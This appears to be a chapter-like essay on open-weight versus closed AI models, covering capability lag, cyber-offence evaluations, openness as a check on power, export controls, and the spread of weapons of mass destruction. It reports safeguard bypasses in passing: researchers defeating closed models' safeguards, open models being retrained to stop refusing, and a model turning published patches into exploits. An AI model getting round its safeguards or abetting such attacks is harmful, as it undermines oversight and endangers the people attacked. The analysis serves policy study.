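The newest cyber figure is at the top of AISI's range, but the gap has not necessarily widened since July, because Epoch AI used different tests and a newer open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and some longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. On one longer attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks, none of which had human defenders.

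A lag in months measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, which doesn't tell us how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. In a June 2026 comparison, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen since it began testing, and AISI does not predict whether open models will match them.

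These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a new model internally for three months and open models match it four months after its release, the company's staff have a seven-month lead.

### What a lag of months is worth

The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast agents improve. If the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's measurements suggest, closed agents with a four-month lead can finish tasks about 2.2 times as long as open agents can. When the best closed agent can do five days' work, the best open agent can do a little over two days' worth, or about a day and a quarter's worth if the lead is seven months. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same leads would let closed agents finish tasks 16 and 128 times as long.

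Open developers might also speed up and shorten the lag, but much depends on how they keep up. One method is distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the answers of a stronger one. A company that expected a decisive lead could stop selling access to its best model, leaving imitators with no answers to copy, so the lag is likely to grow when it matters most.

At today's pace, a leader could use a four-month lead only for methods that need little construction, such as cyberattacks. Defenders can also use this time, which AISI describes as a window for repairing their systems with the best closed models before attackers have equally good ones.

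Individuals are further behind than states because the largest open models need more hardware than most people own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer were up to a year behind the best AI. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a one-year lag means a tenfold difference in task length.

The lag could also grow if developers stopped publishing their models. According to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, most developers who want a model they can run themselves now start with a Chinese one. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced models, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft covers models above certain sizes and those that rank among the world's ten best, so it could restrict the models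 that keep the lag short. Foreigners could still use these models through websites and apps, but the Chinese provider could cut them off.

### Openness as a check on power

In August 2026 Meta announced that it would publish model weights again, and its head, Mark Zuckerberg, set out his view of AI in a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. The essay asks whether a few institutions will control superintelligence or everyone will be able to use it, and it calls for "balance of power as the foundation of safety", according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. Zuckerberg told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks that others discuss.

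Open release could limit a single actor's power. If everyone has the best models, a few executives cannot keep them to themselves for a coup. A court, an opposition party or a small country with its own copy can keep using it even if a government pressures AI companies. Outside researchers can also examine the weights for hidden loyalties without the developer's permission. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

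This view has wide support in the industry. By early August, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature limits on open models, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that even Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, opposed a blanket ban, as did the chip maker Nvidia. Nvidia has a commercial interest, because people who run their own models need chips.

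Meta's plans also show how limited this check is. Axios reports that everyone would have free or affordable access to Meta's AI, but paying users would get computing power through an auction. Those with more money could run more agents, as the state does in the example of the group and the state. Meta can also change its plans. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* reports that earlier in 2026 Meta refused to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model for safety reasons. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in September Meta still planned to publish version 1.2 but had not decided about the newer version 1.3.

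Open models can also help a would-be dictator. An AI company can refuse to serve him, as Anthropic refused to relax its terms for the US government. If he has the weights of a capable model, he doesn't need a company's consent, and he can train the model to stop refusing his orders, which AISI says is often easy. A model several months behind the best could be enough to replace officials who might disobey. His opponents could run the same model, but he would have the police and most of the chips. Open release may therefore help one person dominate a state, while making it harder for one state to dominate the others.

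### Models that nobody can recall

A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and correct faults. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the model and run it where nobody can monitor them. Publishing too early is therefore harder to correct than publishing too late, since the developer cannot take the model back.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on biology tasks that could have harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete its cyber test. However, Far.ai, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two other closed models,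 from Google and xAI. Those companies can fix their models, but Z.ai cannot fix the copies of GLM-5.2 that people have already downloaded.

Supporters of openness answer that defenders need good models as well. In July 2026, during a test of their cyber skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one such attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly.

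Recent evidence supports Papadatos on speed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the repairs, but users had not yet received them. An attacker can use such a repair to find the flaw, so the outcome depends on how quickly everyone installs the update. Delangue's argument is more convincing for technology companies than for organisations that update their computers slowly.

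### Sharing access without publishing the weights

Developers can share a model's benefits without publishing its weights. The simplest way is to let people use it over the internet, which allows the developer to monitor them. But users then depend on the developer, which can cut them off, so this does little to prevent the concentration of power.

A developer can also give defenders a head start by letting them use a model first. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave selected companies access so they could find and repair flaws in important software. This also let one company choose whom to protect. Having several independent bodies make that choice would reduce the company's power, but the process would take longer.

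American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it on the condition that they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent experts have assessed the risks. The institute admits that these models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' own secrets, and that few may meet all three conditions.

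Governments could control chips instead of models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making access to advanced chips depend on safety and security standards. A state that broke the rules could lose its supply, or the supplier could switch off that state's chips remotely. Because few firms make these chips, Brundage thinks governments could keep track of where the most advanced ones are, though he accepts that they could not monitor every small AI system. A remote switch would also give great power to whoever held it, and a state that could turn off every rival's chips would have the kind of advantage that open release is meant to prevent.

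### Wider access to mass destruction

Fearon, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI's main danger is that it will give more people access to weapons of mass destruction and make it easier for small groups to turn a society against itself, not that one state will dominate the world. He presents this as a guess, but writes that if AGI enabled anyone to make and release a deadly, highly infectious disease, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

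Wider access raises the risk by giving more malicious people the skill to act. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would release such a disease if they could. If only 10,000 people have the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to malice, the chance that any of them would release it is about 0.1%. If AI gave the skill to 100 million people, about ten of them would.

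Fearon notes that producing and delivering a biological or chemical weapon on a large scale is a separate barrier from skill, and gives the authorities more chances to notice. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and the will to kill, but its biological attacks in the 1990s failed, partly because it lacked expertise. AI might give such a group expertise, but it might also help others produce vaccines faster.

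Nuclear weapons have a stronger physical barrier because they need fissile material, which is highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes large, expensive plants that are hard to hide, and even complete instructions from an AI agent would not supply the material. A group could try to steal it, but states guard it closely. Fearon expects AGI to widen access to nuclear weapons less than to biological ones, though it might help more states build them and help groups spread radioactive material.

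He also worries about subversion, in which individuals and small groups use AI to run influence campaigns that spread distrust and make it harder for a society to act together. He thinks this is already happening and needs little help from AI. Subversion could also hinder an ambitious state, because turning AI into military power takes the cooperation of many people. A ruler who already had obedient machines would depend on that cooperation much less.

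### Why the power to destroy is not the power to rule

A group that could kill millions of people would have enormous absolute power, but it could not collect taxes, run courts or keep a city supplied. It would have to threaten governments into doing these things. Such threats work only if a government believes that obeying will prevent the harm, and it can seldom be sure that a hidden group speaks for all its members or will keep its promises. Even nuclear-armed states, which can make clearer threats, have often failed to get what they demanded.

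Wider access makes each group's threats less useful. Suppose twenty groups can each carry out a terrible attack, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack is about 18%. If the government gives one group everything it wants and that group becomes harmless, the chance falls only to about 17%. So the government has little reason to give in, particularly if the other nineteen make conflicting demands or learn from the concession that threats work.

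A group that did take over a country would also become easier to deter, because nuclear-armed states could threaten its capital, army and economy as they threaten one another's. Access to highly destructive weapons may therefore not help a group rule a state, even if it helps the group destroy one.

However, a frightened population may give its own government more power. After a major attack, people might accept constant surveillance or emergency rule, and a leader could restrict advanced AI to organizations he controlled. The attack might therefore help that leader rule alone, even though the attackers would not rule anyone themselves.

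### Attackers whom retaliation cannot reach

Threats of retaliation deter an attacker only if it expects to be caught and has something to lose. Let G be what the attacker gains, i the chance that the victim identifies it, and C what it would then lose. Retaliation deters the attack if

iC > G.

Suppose G is 5 and C is 100. A state that launches missiles has perhaps a 90% chance of being identified, so its expected loss is 90 and it should not attack. A hidden group with a 3% chance of being identified has an expected loss of only 3, which is less than G, so the threat does not deter it. C is also lower for a group without territory, because it has no cities to lose. If its members are willing to die, C may be so low that even certain identification would not stop them.

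Open agents make it harder to identify an attacker. A company that sells access to a closed model has records of its users, but someone who runs an open model on private computers leaves no records with a provider. Many attackers may use the same model, so recognising the model would not reveal who was responsible. States can exploit this by acting through groups that seem independent, and a group could try to make its attack look like the work of a state. If the victim had nuclear weapons and retaliated against that state, a few people could start a war even if they were too weak to win one.

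Defenders can still try to make attacks fail, but in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a low chance of success deters attackers only if attempts are expensive. At advertised prices, a long attempt at one of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 with two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as the others, but 1,000 attempts with it would cost about $1,200. If those attempts were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Real defenders might notice the early attempts and block the rest, which AISI's simulated networks could not do.

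Fearon is less worried about states using biological and chemical weapons, because they fear retaliation and must protect their own people from any disease they release, and arms control restrains some of them. He thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in keeping such weapons from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But biological weapons are harder to control than nuclear ones, because medical research needs many of the same tools and inspectors would struggle to tell permitted research from prohibited work. A government that monitored every laboratory and large computer closely enough to prevent such attacks would also have much of the surveillance that a person needs to rule alone.
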